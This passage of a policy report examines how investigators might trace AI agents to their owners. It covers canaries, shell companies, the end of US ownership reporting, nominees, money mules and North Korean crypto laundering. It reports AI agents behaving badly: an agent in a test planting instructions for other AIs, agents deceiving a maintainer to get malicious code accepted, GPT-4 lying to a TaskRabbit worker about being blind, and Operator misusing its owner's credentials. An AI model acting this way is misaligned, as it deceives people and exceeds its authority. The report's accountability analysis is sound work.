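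Investigators can also use records to find patterns that no single victim would notice. If an agent cheats 500 shops out of $12 each, perhaps none of them will bother to report it, but the card issuer could see all 500 payments. AISI connected its 19 cases to a few lines of activity because it had the full record of every run, while the maintainer saw only what the agents posted.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents to employees, brokers and others who act for someone else and may know more than that person or pursue different aims. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor it and punish misconduct. Kolt doubts that these will be enough for software that acts very quickly, at a large scale and for reasons people cannot interpret. He would keep liability but add new technical and legal systems that make agents' actions visible.

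The July incident illustrates his concern about speed. Even if a court had held AISI liable the following month, the ruling would have come too late to help the maintainer, who needed to recognise the malicious code before accepting it.

### Tracing an agent from outside

The operators in these incidents knew which agents were theirs, but the people dealing with the agents did not know who ran them. The police received a message that appeared to come from a possible witness, and the maintainer was arguing with people who did not exist. If Anthropic and AISI had said nothing, the police and the maintainer would have had great difficulty finding the operator. Payment records would not have helped, because neither had received a payment to trace.

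Chan and colleagues propose identity binding for agents. A phone call made by an agent, for example, could carry a tag that identifies the person controlling it, which would help address scams. But people can strip out such tags, and many websites know their users only by a pseudonym.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find an agent's owner without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content, where the unknown agent will read them. An agent that uses a commercial model sends much of what it reads to the model's provider. The provider can search its records for the canary and find the customer account it came from.

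A simple canary might be an unusual string of words. In tests on real agents, such strings worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. An owner who wants to hide could filter them out, so the paper also proposes semantic canaries, which carry the signal in the meaning of the text and survive paraphrasing. Removing these also damages the information the agent needs for its task. In the tests, semantic canaries were robust against evasion attempts.

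The maintainer could, for example, have put a canary in a reply to one of the suspicious accounts. If the agent using that account had read the reply, the model provider could have found AISI's account, and AISI could have stopped the run. This might have been faster than following a payment through an exchange and a bank.

It would still require someone to suspect the agent while it was active, and a provider that keeps records and is willing to search them. Customers may object to that record-keeping on privacy grounds. If the agent runs an open-weight model, there is no provider to ask, and investigators must again rely on tracing its payments.

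### Owners whom liability does not reach

Liability works best when the agent's owner has money, is within reach of a court, monitors the agent and wants to avoid harm. Many owners will not meet all four conditions.

If the company in the earlier example has only $100,000, it cannot pay for $500,000 of damage, and lawyers would call it judgment-proof. Monitoring then saves it at most 4% of $100,000, or $4,000 a year, so it will skip the $10,000 monitoring even if every victim can find it. Lawmakers could require insurance before anyone runs a high-risk agent, which would give the insurer a reason to demand monitoring. A spending cap also works equally well whether the owner is rich or poor, but it limits only harm that the agent must spend money to cause.

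An owner abroad may have plenty of money but be hard to hold accountable. Suppose an agent run from another country collects $400 deposits on flats that do not exist. Each victim can learn the owner's name, but a foreign lawsuit would cost more than the deposit, and the owner's government may not help. A card network can order the merchant's acquirer to drop the merchant without that government's cooperation. For this kind of fraud, refusing payments is much more useful than knowing the owner's name. Refusing payments does less against an agent that breaks into computers from abroad and asks nobody for money.

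Some owners will stop supervising their agents because they die, close their company or forget that an agent is running. An investigator may then identify the owner but find nobody who responds or remembers the password. Lack of money can eventually stop an abandoned agent, since its server and model provider must be paid. An agent that earns its own income may continue much longer, especially if it also holds the key to its wallet.

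A mandate that expires unless the owner renews it each month would deal with abandoned agents more directly. The agent could run unsupervised for at most a month if the model provider or host enforces the expiry. If only the bank enforces it, the agent can no longer pay for anything but can still do anything that is free.

An agent may also misuse passwords or cards that its owner gave it for another purpose, as Operator did on a small scale. Tracing the payment then leads to the owner, who is both the responsible principal and the person who lost money. They will usually want to help and can change the passwords or cancel the card as soon as they notice. A "know your agent" record could help show that the software made the purchase, but a fast alert would probably save the owner more money.

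A hijacked agent makes the trail more misleading. One agent in AISI's test tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. If another company's agent had obeyed, its logs and payments would have pointed to that company. Investigators would have found a real, verified owner who knew nothing about it, and would still have had to trace the source of the instructions.

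The last kind of owner wants the agent to cause harm. Better monitoring doesn't help, because the owner wants the harm it reveals. Chan and colleagues expect that linking actions to people would discourage misuse, and it probably would for anyone with a job and a home to lose. It would do little against someone who expects to flee before the police arrive, so the bank, the model provider or the host would have to stop the agent directly. A malicious owner who prefers to stay can put the account in the name of a nominee or a shell company.

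## Shell companies, nominees and hired people

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, sign a contract with a hosting firm and own an AI agent. All its documents may be genuine. Whether an investigator can trace the company to a person depends on who had to record the owner's name, and when. In 2026, the US government permanently gave up collecting most owners' names and let banks ask for them less often.

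### The end of the American register

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, was meant to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. From January 2024, about 32 million companies had to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Courts in Texas twice blocked the requirement nationwide. Soon after it came back into force, the Treasury announced in March 2025 that it would not enforce the requirement against Americans or their companies.

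FinCEN made that exemption permanent on August 11, 2026. About 20,000 companies still have to report, roughly one in 1,600 of the original number. All were formed abroad and have registered to do business in a US state, and they report only their foreign owners. A foreign company whose owners are all American must still file a report about itself but leaves the owners out, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains.

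FinCEN had already received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. It plans to delete the information about Americans all at once and has asked the National Archives for permission. The public had until November 30 to comment on the request, according to Pycraft (2026) in *FATF US evaluation 2026*.

On October 27, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting requirement and halt the deletion. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If they win after the deletion, companies may have to report again, and the names of people who owned them in 2024 could be hard to recover.

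### The government's case

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" in fighting crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree, and both did. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the interim rule that came before the permanent one, explains the reasoning.

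Much of the case against beneficial ownership reporting concerns cost. FinCEN had estimated that first reports would take $21.7 billion worth of labour in the first year, or about $680 for each of the 32 million companies. Most of these are small businesses whose owners have done nothing wrong. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, Secretary Scott Bessent said ending the requirements would spare "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security.

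FinCEN kept the requirement for foreign companies because it considers them riskier. It cites a FATF study of money-laundering cases, in which most cases involving shell companies included one located abroad. This finding supports FinCEN's view less than it seems to, because a Delaware company is foreign to an investigator in France.

FinCEN acknowledged that the exemption could help criminals and that it had not done the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost reports. It expected banks' customer checks to make up for some of the loss.

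The argument that a register burdens honest businesses is stronger if nobody verifies the entries, because an honest baker would spend time filling in the form while a launderer could enter a false name. But a false entry is an offence that a prosecutor can charge, often more easily than the laundering. It also matters less than the government suggests that most small businesses are honest, because a shell company is useful to a criminal when it looks like one of them. An investigator can use the register to look up one suspicious company even if the others on it are honest.

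### What banks must still ask

Bisanz and colleagues note that the August rule leaves in place banks' own checks on who owns a company, and that FinCEN still considers those checks an important control. Sanneh (2026) writes in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the government's database to help with them.

When a company opens its first account, the bank must still collect the name, date of birth, address and identification number of each beneficial owner. FinCEN's order of February 13, 2026 lets the bank skip this step for later accounts unless doubts arise or its risk procedures require a check. If those procedures require one, the bank may still reuse its old information if the customer confirms that it is correct, according to DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements*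 (2026).

Sanctions law gives banks a reason to go further. If people on the sanctions list together own 50% or more of a company, the company is blocked too, even if it is not on the list itself. A bank that deals with the company breaks the law even if it didn't know who the owners were. FinCEN can also revoke the February order at any time, so DLA Piper advises banks to think carefully before relaxing their procedures.

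The two changes are easier to defend separately than together. FinCEN justified the exemption in March 2025 partly by pointing to banks' checks, and less than a year later it reduced how often banks have to carry them out.

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her design company in 2025 and sells the company to a stranger in 2027. The stranger then opens five more accounts at the same bank and gives each one to an AI agent. Unless the bank hears about the sale or its own procedures prompt a check, it does not have to ask who owns the company now. Under the original reporting rule, the company would have had 30 days to tell FinCEN about its new owner. Without that report, an investigator who traces one of the agents' payments will find the designer's name and have to rely on her to identify the buyer.

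### FATF's evaluation

FATF (2026) published its evaluation of the United States on December 1. Its assessors visited in March, so they examined the interim exemption rather than the August rule. Pycraft quotes the report at length.

FATF gives separate ratings for a country's laws and for how well they work in practice. On company ownership, the American ratings have changed as follows:

| | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
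|---|---|---|---|
| Law on company ownership | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Effectiveness in practice | Low | Not reassessed | Low |

FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) announced that FATF had raised a US rating from non-compliant. According to JD Supra, FATF based the upgrade partly on the Corporate Transparency Act, which the US government began to dismantle a year later.

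FATF's evaluation called the American system "mature and highly capable" and found it highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven outcomes. The Treasury presented the result as recognition that the system works. FATF gave its lowest rating on the other two outcomes, ownership transparency and the supervision of non-financial businesses. Supervision received that rating because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies remain outside comprehensive AML rules.

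FATF objected that the American register leaves out domestic companies and American owners and that nobody checks what the remaining companies submit. State registries, where people create companies, generally do not ask who the beneficial owners are. FATF concluded that the United States "did not demonstrate that the substantially narrowed reporting scope remains proportionate" to the risks.

The assessors accepted that American authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but objected that the information is scattered and slow to obtain, so authorities cannot look for suspicious companies systematically. A prosecutor with a year and a team of analysts may well find the owner of a shell company, but a bank or hosting firm that has to decide within hours whether to suspend an AI agent probably won't.

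FATF gave the United States three years to make accurate ownership information available to federal authorities and to remove the exemption for American owners. It also placed the country in enhanced follow-up, the stricter of its two monitoring processes. Enhanced follow-up is separate from the grey list and much milder. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had asked for better ownership information in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026). Neither organisation can force Congress or the Treasury to act.

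European experience gives some idea of what an ownership register can achieve. A directive adopted in 2015 required EU countries to keep such registers, and some opened them to the public. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how campaigners used Slovakia's register in 2018 to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its register, more companies deregistered there than registered, for the first time in the country's history. Some owners probably closed their companies to avoid disclosure, though a register in one country may also just lead owners to use companies in another.

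### Asking for an anonymous company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger could set up a company anonymously. Posing as consultants who wanted to keep their identity private, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company formation firms in 182 countries (*Global Shell Games*, 2014). International standards called for these firms, which set up companies for clients, to identify the people behind them.

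Some emails came from an ordinary, low-risk customer. Others suggested corruption or terrorism, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers chose at random which firm received which email, so they could measure how each change affected the answers.

In 48% of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of asking for none, a customer who receives five replies has a 71% chance of finding at least one firm that doesn't ask for documents (1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71).

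Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One likely reason is that rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to be stricter while demanding less of their own firms. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra made them noticeably less likely to ask for documents. Emails that hinted at terrorism received fewer replies, so some firms noticed an obvious danger, but many showed little sensitivity to risk.

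The experiment's emails only began a purchase, so a firm that asked for nothing in its first reply might still have asked for a passport before registering the company. The researchers also could not tell whether firms that ignored them were being careful or were just busy. The emails are well over a decade old, and some countries have tightened their rules since. The American findings may be less out of date, because FATF found in 2026 that American formation firms were still outside comprehensive AML rules.

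The three researchers later applied the method to banks in *Banking Bad?*, requesting accounts on behalf of companies with different risk profiles. They found little sign that banks treated the riskier-looking ones more strictly. This is a problem for the whole system of customer checks, which depends on firms looking harder at riskier customers. A "know your agent" label that marks some AI agents as high-risk would help only if banks acted on it.

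In the early 2010s, it took a research team to write to thousands of formation firms and keep track of their answers. An AI agent could now do the same work in a day for a few dollars, and it would need only one careless firm. To notice such a campaign, formation firms would have to tell their competitors which requests they had refused, much as banks share information about fraud.

### A company with no humans in it

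The discussion so far rests on the assumption that every company has a human behind it, however well hidden. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already allows companies with no human behind them.

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a popular American form of company whose owners are called "members". The members sign an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions, and state laws largely let them choose its terms. Bayern reasons that the agreement can tie the company's decisions to almost any event, including the output of a computer program. If the last human member then leaves and the company continues to exist, the software alone decides the company's legal acts. The software would then control a company that can own property, make contracts and sue, without the law having recognised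 the software as a person.

Under the model law that many states have followed, an LLC whose last member leaves dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. He also argues that two companies could each be the other's only member, so neither would ever be without one.

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted this reasoning and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human competitors. One reason is that the threat of prison does not deter a program. The company would also give the program an identity, so people who dealt with it might never learn that no human was in charge.

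Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern's reading stretches the statutes too far. Legislators wrote them for people doing business together, and a judge could reasonably conclude that a company with no members has ended. Delaware's LLC statute, for example, generally requires a company to dissolve when no members remain, unless someone arranges for a new one. A court could also hold the founder responsible for the software's actions, and a legislature could settle the matter by requiring every company to have a human member.

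LoPucki anticipated that last reply. States compete for company registration fees, and a company can easily move to another state or country, so a ban in one place might achieve little. Governments would also struggle to enforce a ban because they often don't know who controls the companies they have created. The August rule strengthens this objection. A federal register of owners might have revealed a company that could not name any human, but domestic companies no longer have to name anyone.

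No reported court decision appears to have tested Bayern's argument. A 2021 Wyoming law comes close to the idea by letting some blockchain-based organisations register as LLCs managed by algorithms, but it still assumes that the company has members.

Banks' ordinary checks on customers are a more immediate obstacle than the courts. An American bank must record one individual with significant responsibility for running each company, and a company with no humans could not truthfully name one. It could hold cryptocurrency in a self-hosted wallet, but it would need a person willing to be named on the form before it could open a bank account.

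Memberless companies matter less in practice than the legal debate suggests, because a sole owner can give an agent almost as much freedom by letting it make every decision and never looking at the results. There is no legal doubt that such a company exists, but it does have an owner whom someone can take to court.

### People who lend their names

Some nominees are lawful. A company may need a director who lives in the country where it is registered, and an investor may have good reasons to keep their name out of public records. Nominees become a problem when they sign whatever they receive without knowing what the company does. In 2012, the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported on 28 nominee directors who together represented more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each, which is far too many for one person to supervise the companies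 or their software.

An investigator who traces a company to its nominee finds a real person with a valid passport, as the bank did. The nominee may know the client's name, but often knows only the formation firm that pays the fee. That firm may be in another country, and its file may contain the name of another company. But the threat of prosecution can persuade the nominee to hand over emails and contracts.

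A nominee can also help stop an agent. As the company's director on paper, they may have legal authority to close its bank account or cancel its hosting contract, even if they have never used that authority. But they have no control over a crypto wallet whose key they have never seen.

Money mules receive stolen or disguised money in their own accounts and pass it on, usually for a small share. Some do this knowingly, while others think they have a job processing payments from home or are helping someone they met on a dating site. North Korea's remote workers use similar intermediaries to receive their wages.

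A money mule's bank checked the mule's identity correctly, often years before any crime. The account may show an ordinary history of wages and rent, then a large deposit and a transfer out within hours. A month later, an investigator finds a named person, a nearly empty account and perhaps some messages from a recruiter who used a false name. The bank may recover some money from the mule, who can end up with a criminal record and a debt far larger than the fee for moving the money.

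Police identify far more mules than recruiters. In a 2021 operation, police forces working with Europol, the EU's police agency, identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters, or about 57 mules for each recruiter. Part of the gap exists because one recruiter can use many mules. Mules are also easier to identify because their real names are on the accounts, while a recruiter may have left only a username.

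An AI agent could recruit more money mules than a human recruiter can, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once, in any language. The people it recruits may never suspect that they are talking to software. Banks would then see more new mules with clean histories, who are the hardest to distinguish from ordinary customers. A bank might still notice the sudden deposit and delay the payment that follows it, but better identity checks would not help, because every mule would pass them.

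### People whom agents hire

Most people who work for an AI agent will be neither nominees nor money mules. An agent might pay someone to photograph a building, translate a letter or collect a parcel, all of which can be legal. The worker gives the agent something it lacks, such as a body or a phone number, without moving money for it.

The worker may not know who the employer is. In the TaskRabbit case that Denton cites, the worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that a vision impairment made the images hard to see, according to OpenAI's 2023 system card for the model. The worker then solved the puzzle. Researchers were running that test and would have identified themselves to anyone who asked seriously, but an agent with a malicious owner would have no one behind it who would do that.

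Suppose an agent pays a student in Leeds £40 to collect a parcel that turns out to contain stolen bank cards. The police identify the student from security camera footage, and he shows them the job on his phone. The platform that advertised the job tells them that a company in Wyoming paid for it by card. The company's bank names its manager, who is a nominee, and she names the formation firm that hired her. The firm has an email address for its client and a record of a cryptocurrency payment.

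The student, the platform, the bank and the nominee all answered truthfully. Each firm also holds the documents the law requires of it, including the Wyoming firm, which has no general duty to identify its client. The police have learned the names of two people, but neither controls the agent.

Following the chain also takes time. If the platform needs two weeks to answer, the foreign bank four months, and the nominee and the formation firm a month each, the police take more than six months to reach the email address. An agent that arranges one parcel a day would have arranged about 190 by then.

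A trace has to succeed at every step, so it can often fail even when the records are moderately good. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of leading to the next, the whole trace succeeds only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Ten parcels would give the police ten chances to start, but all ten traces may lead to the same company and the same nominee. If she knows nothing, the other nine traces add very little, whereas at least one of ten independent traces would almost certainly succeed.

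The police may do better to start with the job platform, which can see every task the company has posted and close its account the same day. This would stop the parcels sooner than finding the owner would, at least until the agent opens an account elsewhere. The student can also tell the police where he was supposed to deliver the parcel, though the person receiving it may be another stranger the agent hired.

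## How North Korea launders stolen cryptocurrency

When North Korea steals cryptocurrency, investigators often name it as the culprit within days, unlike in the parcel example, where the police knew about the crime but could not find the person behind it. The country has been under United Nations sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006, several governments watch its hackers closely, and anyone can follow the stolen tokens on public ledgers. But North Korea has more staff, patience and political protection than almost any other thief, which makes it the hardest existing test of financial controls.

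Much of the public evidence comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which 11 countries set up after Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the UN's monitoring panel. The team's October 2025 report often relies on information from unnamed member governments, which outsiders cannot check. Token movements are easier to verify because several companies trace them separately, although they sell tracing tools and so have a reason to show that tracing works.

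### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about 500,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from Bybit, one of the largest crypto exchanges. Estimates of its value range from $1.4 billion to almost $1.5 billion. According to MSMT, the hackers had broken into the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software and changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The FBI soon blamed North Korea, and Fortune (2025) reported that the theft made up roughly 40% of cryptocurrency stolen that year.

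Researchers identified the first addresses involved within 18 minutes, according to Hacken, a blockchain security company. Bybit worked with others, including the stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle, to freeze more than $40 million in one day, according to CryptoNewz's *Chainalysis Links Bybit’s $1.46 Billion Loss to North Korean Hackers*. Bybit also offered up to 10% of any recovered money to people who helped retrieve it.

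By March 4, 11 days after the theft, the thieves had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze, and spread it across 6,954 wallets, ForkLog reported.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published updates on how much of the money investigators could still trace. The March 4 figures come from the same ForkLog report, the next set from Digital Money Box's *Bybit*, and the April figures from a later ForkLog article.

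| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| About March 20 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| April 21 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The share that had "gone dark" fell in March, probably because investigators recovered some lost trails. It then more than tripled as the thieves used mixers, services that pool many people's tokens so that outsiders cannot tell whose are whose. Investigators could still follow more than two thirds of the money two months after the theft, but they could do little about it, because tracing stolen bitcoin to an address does not reveal the secret key needed to move it.

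In June 2025, FATF reported that only 3.8% of the money had been recovered, the same share that Zhou had called frozen. But frozen tokens are not recovered until a court or the company holding them returns them to the victim.

The blockchain-analysis company Elliptic estimated that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. MSMT concluded that they had "likely" cashed out all the stolen funds by September 2025. A US government editorial, VOA's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*, later repeated this conclusion without the word "likely".

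"All" must be a slight exaggeration, because Bybit (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that about $30.5 million more remained frozen at more than 28 companies. The total, $78.9 million, is between 5% and 6% of what the thieves took. Bybit has also sued North Korea in Washington and won an injunction that forbids anyone to move certain stolen assets while the case continues. An exchange that does business in America will probably obey it, but the order has no effect on cash in a Chinese bank account.

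### From tokens to cash

MSMT describes a common pattern with many variations. The thieves exchange the stolen funds for cryptocurrencies that are hard to freeze, use mixers and transfers between blockchains to make the funds harder to trace, and may then leave them in self-hosted wallets. Near the end, they convert the funds into stablecoins and sell these to over-the-counter (OTC) brokers, traders who deal directly with their clients. The broker, usually in China, keeps a share and deposits the rest as ordinary money in bank accounts that North Korea controls, often under Chinese citizens' names.

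The thieves need only software until they reach the broker. Selling the tokens requires a person with bank accounts and plenty of cash, so this off-ramp is a bottleneck. The Bybit theft was so large that North Korea probably had to find more brokers than usual. One broker in Hong Kong had handled more than $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025, and one in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, only some of it from Bybit.

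Brokers are plentiful, however. A document from the Senate Banking Committee cites a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese laundering networks processed more than $16 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day. It also cites an estimate of more than $100 billion from TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis. The sixfold difference suggests that nobody knows the true amount very well. Even on the lower estimate, about every 32 days the networks process as much as was stolen from Bybit.

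Investigators know who some of the brokers are. Since 2023, MSMT members have given China details about five people, including some combination of photographs, identity documents, addresses and bank account numbers. China gave no sign that it had acted. A "know your agent" register could hardly produce better information about an agent's owner, but such information helps only if the brokers' government is willing to use it.

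Some deals do not need a broker. In 2025, a North Korean buyer planned to pay for an armoured vehicle worth nearly $1 million in Tether's stablecoin, USDT. In late 2024, North Korean officials had a contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million, also in USDT. MSMT notes that using USDT is easier and safer than carrying cash across borders. However, it leaves North Korea holding tokens that Tether can freeze.

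Laundering also takes skill, which not every North Korean thief has. In March 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole about $62.5 million in ether through Munchables, a blockchain game whose development team included one of them. The money was on a small blockchain called Blast. Outside services could move it off quickly, but only 3 ether at a time, so moving it all would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own service had no such cap but required a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed out only $6,220 and returned the stolen funds the next day, after talking to Blast's creator. The waiting period and the outside services' shortage of money did more to prevent laundering than the freezes did in the Bybit case.

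### The thefts of 2026

In April 2026, thieves took $285 million from Drift and about $300 million from Kelp DAO, two decentralised finance (DeFi) platforms, where programs on a blockchain carry out trades and loans. FATF (2026) attributes two major DeFi thefts that month to North Korea and calculates that they made up about 76% of the year's hacking losses. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) described the thieves moving $175 million from Kelp DAO into new wallets while parts of the industry tried to block them.

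On October 29, thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, more than four times the Bybit amount. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The company publicly blamed a North Korean group about eight hours after the money began to leave. Part of its evidence was that the stolen tokens had been mixed with money from a September theft at another exchange, Bitget, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026).

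Freezes were much more successful after the Binance theft than after the Bybit theft. They began within 54 minutes of the first withdrawals and had stopped about $2.8 billion, or 44% of the total, by the time Chainalysis published its findings. The type of assets stolen probably explains much of the difference. Stablecoin issuers could freeze some of the tokens taken from Binance, whereas Bybit had lost ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. But about $3.6 billion from Binance remained unfrozen, roughly two and a half times the entire Bybit theft.

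The annual totals have risen steeply:

- In 2024, North Korea stole $1.2 billion, according to MSMT figures in The Express Tribune.
- In 2025, it stole more than $2 billion, according to the State Department, as reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).
- In 2026, it has stolen $7.4 billion of a total of $12.8 billion since 2017, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

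The Binance theft accounts for about 86% of the 2026 figure. Without it, North Korea would have stolen about $1 billion, less than in either of the two previous years. TRM Labs had counted $643 million stolen by North Korea in the first half of 2026, out of $972 million stolen worldwide, according to the Thai news site RYT9. One failure at a large exchange can therefore outweigh a year of better controls everywhere else.

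These totals measure how much North Korea stole. It is harder to know how much it managed to spend, because brokers take a share, prices change and some tokens are frozen. Still, the thefts have continued for years, so the thieves must expect to keep enough of the money to make stealing it worthwhile.

### Stablecoin freezes and the coin designed to resist them

A stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet without asking a foreign government for help. MSMT observes that the thieves hold USDT and other stablecoins only briefly, and that a platform's reputation for helping the police may deter them from using it. The risk of a freeze therefore also affects money that is never frozen, because it pushes thieves into bitcoin and other assets that are harder to spend.

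The thieves usually convert the stolen funds back into stablecoins just before selling them to a broker. An issuer that recognises the tokens has a short time to freeze them before the broker pays. After that, a freeze hurts the broker, or whoever bought the tokens from the broker, and North Korea keeps the money. A late freeze could still be useful, because a broker who has lost a few million dollars may charge more next time or refuse the deal.

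FATF (2026) reports that Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. It served organised scam networks as well as North Korea, whose thefts supplied at least $37 million, or less than 1% of the total. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar-pegged stablecoin, which it advertised as immune to freezing. FATF sees a direct causal link between the two events.

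Anyone who accepts a coin like this has to trust Huione to exchange it for dollars, and Huione has to keep those dollars somewhere, perhaps in a bank that can freeze them. Few ordinary shops or hosting companies are likely to take it. It may be more useful among criminals who already deal with each other, because they can pass it around for a long time before anyone needs dollars.

Governments found Huione hard to shut down. Three members of MSMT raised concerns with Cambodia in late 2024, and Cambodia's central bank declined to renew the licence of the group's payments company, Huione Pay, but the company kept operating. In October 2025, FinCEN issued a final rule cutting the group off from the American financial system. The rule works indirectly, because banks elsewhere risk losing their own access to dollars if they deal with Huione.

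### Exchanges, the travel rule and decentralised finance

Exchanges that identify their customers can stop stolen money when they know which addresses to look for. According to Hacken, about $150,000 stolen from Bybit reached an exchange, and investigators' warnings led to its seizure. In early March 2025, Bybit's website listed seven exchanges as cooperating and one, eXch, as not cooperating. The service swapped cryptocurrencies without asking customers who they were. CryptoNewz's *Bybit CEO* reported that eXch refused to freeze the money and denied laundering for North Korea.

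About $200 million in stolen funds passed through eXch before the German authorities shut it down, two and a half times what Bybit had recovered or frozen by August 2026. Seven other exchanges cooperated, but this did not prevent the laundering because the thieves could use eXch instead.

The travel rule, which requires firms to send customers' names with their transfers, is meant to close such gaps. In FATF's latest survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions, or 83%, said they had passed legislation to apply it to crypto, up from 73% in 2025, but 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any enforcement or supervisory action over it. The 83% figure overstates adoption worldwide, because 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not return the survey and others were not asked this question. The 91 with legislation make up 44% of the network, and the 36 that have taken enforcement or supervisory action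 make up 18%.

Even full adoption of the rule would leave much of North Korea's laundering route uncovered. The rule applies to firms, but the thieves mostly move money between self-hosted wallets and programs. When they do use an exchange, the account is often in the name of someone who lent or sold them an identity. The receiving exchange then gets a real person's name, as the rule requires, but the name doesn't reveal North Korea's involvement.

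Offshore exchanges weaken the system further. They register in one country, often one with little supervision, and serve customers in others. FATF found that some advise customers to disguise their location or give false information. Others pose as ordinary individuals to open accounts at well-regulated exchanges, then use those accounts to trade for customers the regulated exchange has never checked. About a third of jurisdictions with licensing rules require some offshore providers to hold a licence. Regulators have also removed exchanges' apps from app stores and restricted their access to local banks, which can work even when an exchange ignores regulators' letters.

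DeFi services are harder to regulate because there may be no company to license. FATF's standards apply when a person or company controls a service or has enough influence over it. FATF believes this is true of many services described as decentralised, where someone may be able to change the software or may hold most of the votes. But only two of 142 jurisdictions have licensed or registered a DeFi service.

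Some evidence supports FATF's view about control. After the Bybit theft, the decentralised exchange Chainflip announced a software upgrade to keep the thieves out. The 20 largest DeFi services also account for more than 70% of all activity, so a regulator could start with those. However, regulating the services that most ordinary users choose would not necessarily stop thieves, who may be willing to use smaller ones.

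### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. The software checks a cryptographic proof that the user made one of the deposits, without learning which one. People use it to keep salaries or donations private, since anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can otherwise read that address's whole payment history. North Korean thieves also use it to hide where their money came from.

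In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. It said users had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including more than $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Americans could no longer legally use Tornado Cash, but its code kept running. The sanctions probably also made it somewhat less useful to thieves, because a mixer with fewer users hides each of them less well.

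Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to change its central programs, so nobody could alter them, delete them or keep others from using them. The judges reasoned that these programs were not property because nobody could own them, so the Treasury had no power to block them. They acknowledged that the law predates such software but left it to Congress to change.

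The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, a month after the Bybit theft. Around the same time, Zhou named it as one of the mixers the thieves were using to move Bybit's money.

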